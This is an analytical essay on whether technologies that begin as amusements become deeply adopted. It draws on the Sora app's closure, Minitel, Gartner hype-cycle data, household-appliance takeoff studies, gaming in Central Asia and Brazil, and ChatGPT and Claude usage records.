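OpenAI released its Sora app on September 30, 2025. Users typed a description to get a short video with sound, and could put themselves in it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) quotes the company's hope that this would be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the app to become a social network for sharing the videos. The app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

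*OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, published by Neowin, gives monthly downloads from the analytics firm Appfigures: 2.5 million in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. The November peak was partly due to the release of an Android version. Daily use fell earlier. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that it peaked at around a million users shortly after launch and soon dropped by more than half. For several months, then, downloads made Sora look more successful than daily use did.

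Most people who kept the app rarely opened it. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports 4.7 million monthly users in March. If half a million people used the app on a typical day, the average monthly user opened it on about three days that month. This is a rough estimate because the two counts come from different sources.

Sora also lacked a strong network effect. Its users could post their videos on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, where their friends already were, so nobody had to join Sora to watch them. The reposts might have advertised Sora, but Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot* found that the most successful posts on accounts that collected Sora videos all dated from the first week or two.

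The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, puts the cost of the computing time needed to make the videos at about $1 million a day. At half a million daily users, that is $2 each per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of OpenAI's standard subscription. There were also copyright disputes, and some staff worried that low-quality videos would damage the company's name. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, when it was short of computing power and wanted to concentrate on business products. A deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion ended before any money changed hands. The app stopped working on April 26.

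Sora's closure reflects the failure of one product more than of AI video. Kling, a Chinese rival, already had 7.8 million monthly users in March, and its weekly users rose 4 percent in the week after the announcement. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* notes that Google and xAI continued with their own video models while OpenAI cut "side projects". A critic who called Sora a toy was right about the app, but its closure is weak evidence of how deeply people will adopt AI video.

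### Minitel, which people relied on and then replaced

France's state telephone company began giving away small terminals with a screen and keyboard in 1983. Subscribers plugged them into the telephone line to reach services on a national network called Télétel, though most people called the whole system Minitel. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* reports that the system began with a free telephone directory and later offered train tickets, banking, groceries and university registration, for which the government eventually made Minitel compulsory. By 1993 the company had distributed about 6.5 million terminals.

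Minitel's most notorious services were the *messageries roses*, or pink chat rooms, where users paid by the minute to flirt with strangers. Many of these strangers were hired staff, often young men posing as women. OECD's *L'expérience française du Minitel* (1998) reports that people spent nearly 2 million hours a month in these rooms in 1987, almost half of consumer use. The review magazine Inference cites a 1986 study that found chat rooms of all kinds took up 70 percent of connection time in May and June. In 1988, chat made up 35 percent of consumer use outside the directory but only 19 percent of all use, because businesses also used Minitel heavily.

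The OECD credits "pink" chat, or sex chat, with Minitel's early success. According to Inference, a 1986 study estimated that chat rooms earned about 880 million francs a year. The state telephone company charged users through their ordinary phone bills, kept a share and passed the rest to whoever ran the service, so a small firm could make a profit without handling payments. When a member of parliament asked how much the telephone company had earned from the pink rooms in 1987, the government replied in writing that it could not say, partly because the same firms often sold news and games as well (Assemblée nationale, *Minitel*).

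There is also good evidence that Minitel would have spread without the chat rooms. The terminals were free, and 85 percent of users in 1988 had looked something up in the directory in the previous month. Housel and Davidson, whom the OECD cites, argue that the project could never have started without subsidies from ordinary telephone revenue. The OECD found that people who used computers and online services at work tended to use Minitel at home, and it treats business use as one of the main drivers of consumer use. This is the reverse of a technology spreading from play to work.

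The chat rooms also hurt Minitel. Newspapers and opposition politicians attacked them, many employers blocked the main number for consumer services, and monthly use of that number fell by about a quarter between January and November 1987. The government then tried to make Minitel respectable and promoted it to businesses.

A comparison with other countries suggests that free terminals and open access mattered more to Minitel's adoption than sex did. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020) notes that more people had access to Minitel than to the largest American online service of the 1980s, because its terminals were free and nobody had to subscribe. Britain's Prestel and Germany's BTX kept all their content on central computers, while Minitel let thousands of firms run their own machines. This openness allowed both the train timetables and the pink rooms. At first, though, only established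 publishers could charge for services, so some entrepreneurs printed fake newspapers to qualify.

By the 1990s Minitel had considerable breadth but very low intensity, the reverse of Second Life. French people used it for many tasks, and four in five French firms had it. In 1994 about 1.2 million French households had bought something through it, compared with 800,000 American households on the internet. Yet by Odlyzko's figures each terminal was in use for less than three minutes a day. He blames per-minute charges, which exceeded $100 an hour for some services and encouraged users to log off.

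Minitel traffic levelled off after 1993, and the web gradually took over. Odlyzko thinks Minitel's makers designed it too closely around the technology and purposes of the early 1980s. America Online also began as a closed system, but its customers used ordinary personal computers, so it could start offering internet access. France closed Minitel in 2012. By then people could do nearly everything they had done on it somewhere else, so they had depended much more on the services than on the machine.

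### Which features separate the two groups

The table compares these six cases with four that people adopted deeply. The entries are rough judgements, made with the outcomes already known.

| Technology | Most users kept coming back | Cost to users | Room to improve | Network effect | Uses that users or outside firms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Yes | Fell | Large | Strong | Sociable calls |
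| Texting | Yes | Fell | Small | Strong | Teenage chat, protests |
| Web | Yes | Fell | Large | Strong | Most of them |
| Social media | Yes | Free | Large | Strong | Activism, news |
| CB radio | No | Fell | Small | Strong until the channels filled | Speed-trap warnings |
| 3D television | No | Fell | Small, because viewers still needed glasses | None | None |
| Second Life | Only a small core | Free to join | Moderate | Moderate | Nearly everything |
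| Clubhouse | No | Free | Small | Strong | Talk shows |
| Sora | No | Free, at OpenAI's expense | Large | Weak | Few |
| Minitel | Yes, but briefly | Stayed high | Small | Strong | Adult chat, shopping |

Falling prices do not separate the technologies that were deeply adopted from those that were not, since 3D TV sets also got cheaper and Clubhouse was free. Uses added by users do not separate them either, since Second Life's residents built almost everything in it and most people still stayed away. Network effects were also common among the failures, and they can speed up a decline, as they may have done on farm telephone lines.

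A technology's room to improve predicts its adoption better than whether its early uses were trivial, as Evans's comparison of the aeroplane with the Rocket Belt would suggest, but there are exceptions in both directions. Texting hardly changed and still became indispensable to banks, while Sora closed even though AI video was improving rapidly.

The clearest difference between the technologies that lasted and those that faded is whether people kept using them after the novelty wore off. But continued use is partly a measure of deep adoption, so it helps a forecaster only if the drop comes early enough to serve as a warning. Clubhouse's downloads collapsed within two months and Sora's daily use within a few, and the BBC could see the problem with 3D television about two years after the sets went on sale. The CB radio craze lasted about three years, so a check after two would have found people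 still talking on it.

Whether something else soon did the same job better may matter as much as the features in the table. Mobile phones gave drivers a private line, Twitter gave Clubhouse's speakers a larger audience, and the web offered more than Minitel at a lower price. But this is much easier to see in hindsight than in advance.

Ten cases are far too few to settle any of this. All ten are also famous, and products that failed in obscurity may have failed for other reasons.

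### How often hyped technologies succeed

The longest-running source for a larger count of cases is the hype cycle, a chart that Gartner has published every year since 1995. It places new technologies on a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to ordinary use. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) carries the start of a review by the investor Michael Mullany of what became of the technologies on two decades of these charts. His firm, Icon Ventures, says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well". According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), many of the technologies simply died, and some major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

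The Economist's *Free exchange* extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

The one-fifth figure counts only technologies that fell into the trough and recovered. It is not an overall success rate, because many technologies become widely used without a slump. If four in ten recover from the trough, and those make up a fifth of all technologies, then about half of all technologies fell into it. The overall success rate depends on the other half, and ranges from about 20 percent if they all failed to about 70 percent if they all succeeded.

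The data have other weaknesses. David Gerard, a critic of technology hype, points out that Gartner did not derive the curve from empirical studies and that technologies vanish from one year's chart to the next. Smartphones appeared in 2006 already on the upward slope, without having passed through a peak. A technology that disappears may have died, changed its name or become too ordinary to list, and anyone counting them has to decide which.

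Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used sales, a measure that is easier to check. He searched market reports for the sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *Technology Review* chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Four had passed $10 billion a year, 15 had sales between $100 million and $10 billion, and 14 had less than $100 million. He set aside the other seven, such as "enviromatics", as too vague to measure. The four that passed $10 billion are 10 percent of all 40, or 12 percent of the 33 he could measure.

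Funk tended to use generous definitions, counting all of "big data" under data mining, for example, so the true rate may be lower. But the newest technologies had only ten years to grow. Natural language processing, the field that later produced chatbots, still had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion in his count. Sales also don't measure depth of adoption, since people can depend heavily on a free service, as most do on email.

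Neither list can supply a base rate for toys, because the editors and analysts who compiled them chose technologies they took seriously. Estimating one would require listing products that critics dismissed as frivolous when they were new, then tracking all of them for a couple of decades. *Technology Review* relied largely on university researchers, and Funk thinks this biased it towards laboratory science. He found eight technologies that reached $10 billion in sales without ever appearing on its lists, including social networking, with $23.6 billion in 2015.

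## Statistical comparisons across many products and many users

Marketing researchers use yearly sales of household goods in many countries, rather than lists like those Gartner and *Technology Review* drew up, to compare goods people buy for amusement with goods they buy for chores. Sales of goods bought for amusement take off much sooner. It is less clear whether people end up relying on them more.

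### How long a new product takes to catch on

*The International Takeoff of New Products* (Tellis, Stremersch and Yin, 2003) examines how long ten kinds of new household goods were on sale in 16 Western European countries before their sales surged. According to Innovations Report, the goods were refrigerators, freezers, washing machines, dryers, dishwashers, microwave ovens, colour televisions, video recorders, CD players and computers. The data cover 137 of the 160 possible combinations of product and country.

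Tellis and colleagues needed a rule for dating a takeoff, because percentage growth is misleading when sales are tiny. If a country buys 100 dishwashers one year and 300 the next, sales have tripled, but dishwashers have hardly caught on. In 1997, Golder and Tellis had set a growth threshold that falls as sales rise, so a product with tiny sales must grow several times over to cross it. The year of takeoff is the first year in which growth crosses the threshold. Tellis and colleagues adapted this rule for use across countries.

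A simple average of the waiting times would also be misleading, because it would leave out products that had not taken off when the data ended and so make the waits look shorter than they are. The researchers therefore used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product takes off in a given year if it has not already done so. In this model, a dryer that sold slowly for 12 years counts as 12 years in which a takeoff could have happened but did not. The model also estimates how much each feature of the product or the country raises or lowers the yearly chance.

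Suppose, for simplicity, that a product's chance of taking off stays the same every year. A product with a 50 percent chance each year takes off after two years on average, and one with a 12.5 percent chance takes off after eight. After three years, about 88 percent of products with the higher chance would have taken off, but only 33 percent of those with the lower chance.

Tellis and colleagues found that entertainment and information products took about two years on average to take off, while kitchen and laundry appliances took about eight. That six-year gap is as large as the gap between the quickest and slowest countries, Denmark and Portugal, where products took an average of 3.3 and 9.3 years. National culture explained part of the difference between countries, while economic factors explained surprisingly little.

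Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2008), in *Global Takeoff of New Products*, extended the comparison to 16 products in 31 countries, including developing ones, for a total of 430 product-country combinations. They tested 12 possible influences and again found that "fun" products took off substantially sooner than "work" products. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway. Wealth mattered this time, perhaps because the sample included poorer countries.

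Their "fun" category covers goods that people use for information or entertainment, including mobile phones and broadband as well as MP3 players, while microwave ovens and dishwashers count as work. By this definition, a plumber who bought a mobile phone to take bookings was buying a fun product, so fun products are not the same as products with trivial early uses.

The fun products also tend to be newer, and takeoff times have been getting shorter. When MP3 players went on sale, there were chain stores and global advertising that did not exist for the first dishwashers. The model accounts for both a product's age and its type, but with only 16 products it can separate their effects only roughly.

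### Why families bought the television first

Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, found the same pattern over a longer period. In the United States and Britain since the 1920s, electrical appliances for entertainment have spread faster than those for housework. They think entertainment met a compelling need, and that rapid technical innovation kept making it cheaper. They also point out that housework appliances were for women, while the whole family could enjoy a radio or a television.

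In *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, Scott and Pavlisa (2025) restate the argument in terms of who benefits from a purchase and who pays for it. They argue that an hour of entertainment gives more pleasure than an hour of saved work, and that a husband who controlled the money might put his own entertainment ahead of saving his wife housework.

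Their data partly support this. In a 1953 British survey, an extra £10 of a wife's earnings was associated with about twice as large a rise in the chance of owning a washing machine or refrigerator as an extra £10 of her husband's. But they found no clear effect when they measured her bargaining power directly, as her pay divided by his. Many incomes were missing from that test, so it may have been too weak to detect an effect.

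Prices and taxes also affected which appliances families bought. Scott and Pavlisa compare the percentage of households that owned each appliance in ten countries in 1959, and four of those countries illustrate the problem.

| Country | Income per person (1990 dollars) | Refrigerator | Washing machine | Vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,193 | 98 | 93 | 73 |
| England and Wales | 8,571 (whole UK) | 14.6 | 29.3 | 70.5 |
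| Australia | 8,539 | 75 | 39 | 71 |
| France | 7,049 | 18 | 19 | 22 |

Britain and Australia had almost the same income per person and share of homes with a vacuum cleaner, but Australian homes were five times as likely to have a refrigerator. Scott and Pavlisa attribute much of Britain's lag to its governments, which wanted to hold down spending to protect the pound. Between 1951 and 1958, the tax on most household appliances was at least half of the wholesale price, and credit rules often required a cash deposit of half the price. In 1959 a washing machine cost £120 to £174, or nine to thirteen weeks' average pay for a male manual worker. The vacuum cleaner was the cheapest of the three appliances, and British families bought it about as readily as Australians did.

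Better-off British families could also get the same services by sending their washing to a laundry and telephoning an order to a grocer, who delivered it the same day. When taxes fell and women's pay rose in the 1970s, the share of households with a refrigerator climbed from 60 percent in 1969 to 96 percent in 1981.

The British government repeatedly changed its taxes and credit rules in ways that disrupted sales of both televisions and washing machines. Policy can therefore explain why Britain bought appliances later than Australia, but Bowden and Offer's account is a more convincing explanation of why British families wanted a television before a washing machine.

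The slow spread of refrigerators in Britain is poor evidence of how useful they were. In 1959, it reflected tax policy and husbands' preferences as much as anything else, so it was not a reliable sign of weak demand.

### Fast sellers that people gave up

The ten products that Tellis and colleagues studied in Europe are now old enough that we can compare how fast each took off with how long it lasted. The entertainment and information products took off fastest. Computers and televisions are still widespread, but few households now buy CD players, and video recorders have nearly vanished. The last large manufacturer of video recorders stopped making them in 2016. All six of the slower kitchen and laundry appliances are still in ordinary use, and most European households would struggle without a refrigerator.

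People kept watching films and listening to music at home but moved to other devices, much as Minitel's users moved to the web. Entertainment products may be easier to replace because the same film can be watched from a disc or over the internet, while food still needs a refrigerator. Ten products are too few to prove such a rule, but they do show that an early takeoff doesn't guarantee deep adoption.

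Sales figures also cannot show how owners used a product. *Appliances and their impact* uses a 1997 Australian survey that recorded which appliances each household owned and how its members spent their time. Owning appliances rarely reduced the hours that women spent on unpaid work, and some appliances were associated with longer hours. Perhaps families with washing machines washed their clothes more often, or families with the most washing were most likely to buy a machine.

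This does not mean that people could easily do without the machines. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* notes that vacuum cleaners reached American homes just as domestic servants were disappearing. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million, a change from one servant for every 11 households to one for every 17. A housewife with a vacuum cleaner might spend as long on cleaning as before while doing work that a servant had once done, and she would be much worse off without the machine. Neither the date of purchase nor the hours of use would show this.

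The most serious gap for a forecaster is the lack of failed products. All ten products in the European study became familiar household goods, and none failed as 3D television did. A hazard model can account for a product that has not taken off yet, but only if the product is in the data.

Data on only successful products could mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies launch 100 entertainment products and 100 kitchen appliances. Ten of the entertainment products take off, after two years on average, and 20 of the appliances do, after eight. The appliances succeed twice as often, but a researcher with records of only the successes couldn't see that. The researcher would correctly find that the successful entertainment products took off four times as fast, and might wrongly infer that entertainment products were more likely to succeed.

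The comparisons between products therefore cannot test either the neutral or the predictive claim about trivial use. They do support the narrower conclusion that if an amusing product sells widely, it will probably do so early. Rapid sales of an amusing product don't prove that it is a passing craze, since colour television also sold rapidly, and they don't prove that people will adopt it deeply either.

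### Games as a first contact with computers

Even if amusing products are no more likely than others to become indispensable, people who start with amusement might move on to serious uses. Before chatbots, researchers studied this mostly in poorer countries, where governments and charities paid for public computers to help people study and look for work, but found that people also used them to play games.

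In *All Work and No Play?*, Sey and Ortoleva review how people who work on technology for development judge mobile phone use. They find that most projects expect people to use technology mainly for "serious" purposes, although leisure is a prominent part of what users do. They argue that playful use is essential to personal development and helps people adapt to technological change. They base this argument on theories of play, and other evidence would be needed to show that players later turn to other uses.

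For *Computer Games in the Developing World* (2009), Kolko and Putnam surveyed 1,000 people a year in each of four Central Asian countries (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) from 2006 to 2008, 12,000 in all. They then tested how well eight characteristics, such as age and schooling, distinguished people who played computer games from people who did not, and internet users from non-users.

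Ability in English was the strongest of the eight factors for internet use but the sixth strongest for gaming. Years of schooling ranked third for internet use and seventh for gaming. People with little education or English were therefore less disadvantaged in gaming than in internet use, and Kolko and Putnam conclude that games can give them their first experience of a computer.

At one internet café in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, an hour of games cost 1 somoni and an hour on the internet cost 2.5. Some customers may have started with games partly because they were cheaper, just as Americans with flat telephone fees talked for longer.

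Kolko and Putnam also describe people whose enthusiasm for games led them to learn more. Eight neighbours in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, ran a network cable down the outside of their nine-storey block so that they could play together. A young man called Yuri began with a flight simulator at a friend's house, long before his school had computers, and at 19 was an administrator at a gaming café. These stories show that play can teach technical skills, but not how often it does, and Yuri's job was still in gaming.

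The surveys show little sign that games were drawing many new people to computers. The share of respondents who used a computer went from 28 percent in 2006 to 29 percent in 2008, while the share who used a mobile phone rose from 21 percent to 71 percent. Computers were expensive, though, so cost may have outweighed any attraction that games had.

### Players and workers in Brazil

A study in Brazil came closer to testing what players could do. Brazilians with no computer at home often went to a LAN house, a shop full of linked computers that earned most of its money from games. Many of these shops opened after 2004, when the government offered cheap credit for home computers and some people used it to buy several and set up a shop. Politicians and judges often saw LAN houses as a bad influence, and one law banned them within a kilometre of a school until its repeal in 2011. Many government-funded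 computer centres discouraged or banned games and social networks as a waste of the equipment.

Kolko, Racadio and colleagues (2013), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Computer Use*, interviewed 45 customers, mostly at LAN houses, about how they had started using computers. More than 20 percent had started with games and about 35 percent with social networking (including email). Only about 10 percent had started because of school. Twenty of the 45 had first used a computer in a LAN house, more than at home.

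The researchers then gave a practical test to 303 people at 17 public venues. Each person spent about an hour on tasks such as opening a word processor and working with a spreadsheet, while the researchers recorded how much difficulty they had. They also asked which activities each person did on a computer, and whether they did them for school, work or fun. People who used computers mostly for fun were generally as capable as those who used them mostly for study or work. The variety of a person's activities mattered more than formal training or whether the activities were playful.

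This is good evidence that people who mostly play have some practical skill, but weaker evidence that playing gave them that skill. People who are quick with computers may enjoy games more and also do well in tests. Someone who had practised word processing at school would also still count as a player if they now used computers mostly for fun. The finding about variety has the same problem, because capable people find it easier to try many things.

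The researchers also tested people at venues they knew to be full of players. Suppose 100 teenagers try a LAN house for the games. Sixty get bored and stop coming, and 20 of the remaining 40 start doing homework there as well. A researcher who visits later will find that half the players also do homework there, but only 20 of the original 100 took it up, because the 60 who left aren't counted. The interviews have the same problem, since they left out people who began with games and never came back.

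Evidence from Brazil better supports the idea that play can pay for serious use. Kolko and colleagues cite Pâmella Passos's finding that LAN houses once used only for gaming had become places where people also printed documents and looked for jobs, although games still made up most of the use. In poorer communities, LAN houses provided 64 percent of internet access. Without paying players, many of these shops would presumably have closed, leaving job seekers with fewer computers to use. This resembles how chat helped pay for telephone and text networks. It shows that one person's play can help another person's job search, which is different from players changing their own habits.

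### Education and what people do online

Dutch findings are less hopeful. Van Deursen and van Dijk (2014), in *The Digital Divide Shifts to Differences in Usage*, surveyed a representative sample of people in the Netherlands, where most homes already had the internet. People with little education spent more of their free time online each day than highly educated people did. But they leaned towards games and chat, while the highly educated used the internet more for information and personal development. Researchers call the latter uses "capital-enhancing" because they may improve a person's income, education or influence.

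In the Netherlands, where access was no longer the main obstacle, the heaviest leisure users apparently had not caught up in serious use. If play regularly led to serious use, the people who spent the most hours online should gradually have done so. Heavy use went with a narrower range of uses, which is a reason not to treat hours online as a sign of breadth.

The Dutch and Brazilian findings conflict less than they seem to. Kolko and colleagues tested whether people could do a task when asked, while van Deursen and van Dijk asked what people chose to do in their own time. A game player in Rio de Janeiro may be able to use a spreadsheet but have no job that requires one. Education may also explain both what people first do on a computer and what they do later. People who stay in school longer have more essays to write and are more likely to get office jobs. If so, playing games at first would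 be correlated with narrower use later without causing it, and banning the games would not broaden anyone's use.

None of these studies settles whether people who start with play move on to more serious uses, because none compared them with similar beginners who started with work and followed both groups for several years. ChatGPT cohort records follow the same people over time, but a cohort average combines people who started with jokes and people who started with spreadsheets. Brazil could have provided a useful test before chatbots existed, since some neighbourhoods had a public centre that banned games and others had a LAN house that welcomed them. Researchers could have recorded everyone who visited in the first month, including those who soon stopped coming, and checked a few years later which of them used computers for school or work.

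## Usage records: what people do with chatbots

The researchers in Brazil and the Netherlands had to ask people what they did on computers or watch them use one. Companies that run chatbots store the conversations, so they can measure what people do without relying on users' memory or honesty. Games, roleplay and talk about feelings make up a small share of messages on ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. But most messages are unrelated to work, and the share of non-work messages has grown among both long-standing and new users.

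### How a program sorts the messages

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. Most of the team worked for OpenAI, and none of them read any messages. They drew one message at random from each conversation, and a program removed names and other personal details. A language model then classified each message using up to ten earlier ones as context, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear without the request before it, in this case for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

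The model classified each message by whether it was likely to be part of someone's work. Its instructions gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. In a separate step, it assigned one of 24 labels, such as translation or tutoring, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. It also sorted messages by intent into "asking" (seeking information or advice), "doing" (wanting the chatbot to produce something) and "expressing" (neither).

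The team checked the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the model's labels mostly agreed with those of human judges. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to the figures it publishes regularly so that nobody can use the totals to learn about a particular message.

Small labeling errors matter most for rare uses. Suppose 4 messages in 1,000 are roleplay. If the model labels all 4 correctly but also labels 4 other messages as roleplay, the measured share would be twice the true share. If it instead misses 2 of the 4 and mislabels no others, the measured share would be half the true share. Neither error would make roleplay look like a major use, because the measured share would still be below 1 percent.

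### ChatGPT between 2024 and 2025

Chatterji and colleagues combined these labels with OpenAI's exact counts of messages on personal accounts.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

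The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, while their share of all messages fell by 20 percentage points. Someone who saw only the share might conclude that people were giving up ChatGPT for work.

Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and ideas, accounted for about 29 percent of messages. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24 percent by mid-2025. Tutoring and teaching, which are part of practical guidance, accounted for about 10 percent of all messages. Computer programming accounted for 4.2 percent.

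Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent concerned games and roleplay. At the June 2025 volume, those shares would come to about 50 million and 10 million messages a day. Some playful use may also be counted in other categories. Making up a story with the chatbot might count as "write fiction", which is part of the writing category, and a request for fantasy football team names probably counts as practical guidance.

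How much of this is trivial depends on who is judging, as it did with Twitter. The share is 0.4 percent if only games and roleplay count, a little over 2 percent if relationships and personal reflection are added, and 11 percent if every "expressing" message counts. It reaches 73 percent only if everything outside paid work is considered trivial, including a pupil's algebra lesson, a question about a rash and a letter disputing a parking fine.

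Chatterji and colleagues think ChatGPT's effect on home production, the unpaid work people do for themselves and their families, is similar in scale to its effect on paid work and possibly larger. Message counts alone can't establish that, because a question about chest pain and a request for a limerick each count as one message. But the counts do show that critics who say people mostly use chatbots for jokes and company are wrong about ChatGPT.

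### The same users a year later

The work share of messages could fall because new users come for private purposes or because earlier users change what they ask. Suppose 100 people each send the same number of messages, half of them for work. If 100 new people join and send as many messages each, but only a fifth of them for work, the overall work share falls from 50 to 35 percent even though nobody has changed their habits.

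Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by when they signed up, to separate the effect of new users joining from changes in what existing users did. Each new group used it somewhat less for work than earlier groups, but the non-work share also rose within every group. The non-work share for the earliest users closely followed the share for everyone, so changes in what existing users did explain most of the fall in the work share.

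Messages per user also rose in every cohort, which the researchers attribute to better models and to users gradually discovering what the models could already do. This measure counts only people who were active in a given week, but the researchers also published the total messages sent by ChatGPT's first cohort. That total dipped during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025, so these early users as a group were using ChatGPT more.

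This is the opposite of moving from play to work. On personal accounts, people used ChatGPT for a good deal of work in mid-2024 and then increasingly used it for other things. They may not have done less work with it. The work share of messages fell from 47 to 27 percent overall, but a user whose share fell that much would send just as many work messages if their total messages rose by 74 percent.

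Some of the change may also come from people moving their work to accounts bought by their employers, which the data leave out. An office worker whose firm gets company accounts might ask all her work questions there and keep her own account for recipes. The records would then show that she had stopped using ChatGPT for work, even if she was using it for work more than before.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026), a guide for businesses, reports that over a quarter of American workers use ChatGPT for work and claims that people brought it there from their personal lives. That could be true even though the work share fell within cohorts, because the cohort figures would miss a move made in the first few weeks or into company accounts. But the guide doesn't show what people did first.

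The researchers could not settle this either, because their classified messages begin in May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT came out. If the first users came mainly for jokes and poems, these records would not show it.

### Up to September 2026

OpenAI now regularly publishes the same kind of data under the name Signals. The October 2026 release is based on a million classified messages a month. Rijo (2026) went through all 24 of its files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

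| Share of messages on personal accounts | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The 2025 paper's 27 percent for work isn't comparable with this 32.2 percent, so the higher figure doesn't show that work recovered. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI revised the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. Within the new series, work's share has fallen by more than 19 points in 27 months.

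OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use, because they exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Coding has clearly moved to such tools, but that can account for only part of the fall in the work share. If the whole decline in technical help came from people taking work tasks elsewhere, and nothing else changed, the work share would have fallen from 51.6 to about 47 percent. It actually fell to 32.2 percent. The rest of the fall must come from other work that moved elsewhere or from growth in private use, and the files don't show how much each contributed.

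The mix of users also changed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3 to 30.6 percent, and the share from people aged 65 and over rose from 0.9 to 2.7 percent. The files divide messages by age, country and subscription plan but not by sign-up date, so they can't show whether the shift the 2025 paper found within cohorts has continued.

If playful use has grown, it has most likely grown in images. But "images and other media" covers requests to analyse a picture, such as a photograph of a broken boiler, as well as requests to create one, such as a cartoon of the family dog. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) links the recent rise to a new image generator the company released in April.

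That August report presents ChatGPT as moving "beyond answers and into action". Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to produce something at work as outside work. That comparison doesn't show change over time, and work's share of use has been falling. Chatterji and colleagues had found that asking was growing faster than doing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives better evidence of change within work. It reports that creating written and visual materials still led work use on personal accounts but lost share to more specialised tasks, and that health-related documentation was among the fastest growing.

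Messages unrelated to work have some commercial value too. In September 2026 they made up about three quarters of messages on the free plan and 57.6 percent on Go, a cheap subscription. Rijo points out that OpenAI sells advertising only on these two plans.

### Claude and OpenRouter

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, publishes its own usage study, the Economic Index. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude classifies the conversations by answering questions about anonymised transcripts. One question is whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. The ChatGPT figures count both coursework and personal use as non-work.

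*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compares a week of Claude use in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent and coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, leaving work at about 46 percent in both samples. Anthropic attributes the change partly to winter holidays at schools and universities and partly to an influx of new users who were more casual. Work has a larger share on Claude than on ChatGPT, although the shares aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages.

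Anthropic also found that people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38 percent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44 percent for the newest users. Tasks typical of newer users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party. Longer-standing users were more likely to revise manuscripts or work on raising money for a start-up.

This comparison covers different people at one moment, so it doesn't establish that individuals move from play to work, and it needn't contradict the ChatGPT finding. At any given time, ChatGPT's earlier cohorts also used it more for work than later ones did, even as every cohort moved towards private use. Claude's first users may have been programmers who came for work and stayed. Anthropic adds that it can't see people who signed up a year ago and left, and casual users may have been the most likely to leave.

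The next report, *Cadences* (Anthropic, 2026), tracked use hour by hour and found that personal conversations made up about 35 percent of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, people asked for the news at 7 a.m., and requests for advice about sleep peaked around 5 a.m. Questions about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Such questions count as personal when people ask about their own affairs, but few observers would call them trivial. The daily pattern also suggests that some people have built chatbots into their routines, a sign of breadth that a yearly share of messages would not reveal.

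Play makes up a much larger share of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of the service's traffic. Roleplay made up slightly more than half of the text processed by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across all models on the service, programming grew during 2025 from about a tenth of the text to about half.

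The study measured tokens, the word fragments that models process, which exaggerates the size of long conversations. A model has no memory between messages, so the program must resend the whole conversation each time. Suppose every exchange adds 200 tokens. Fifty separate questions use 10,000 tokens. A roleplay of 50 exchanges uses 255,000, because the first request involves 200 tokens, the second 400 and the last 10,000. The roleplay uses about 25 times as many tokens, though the user sent the same number of messages.

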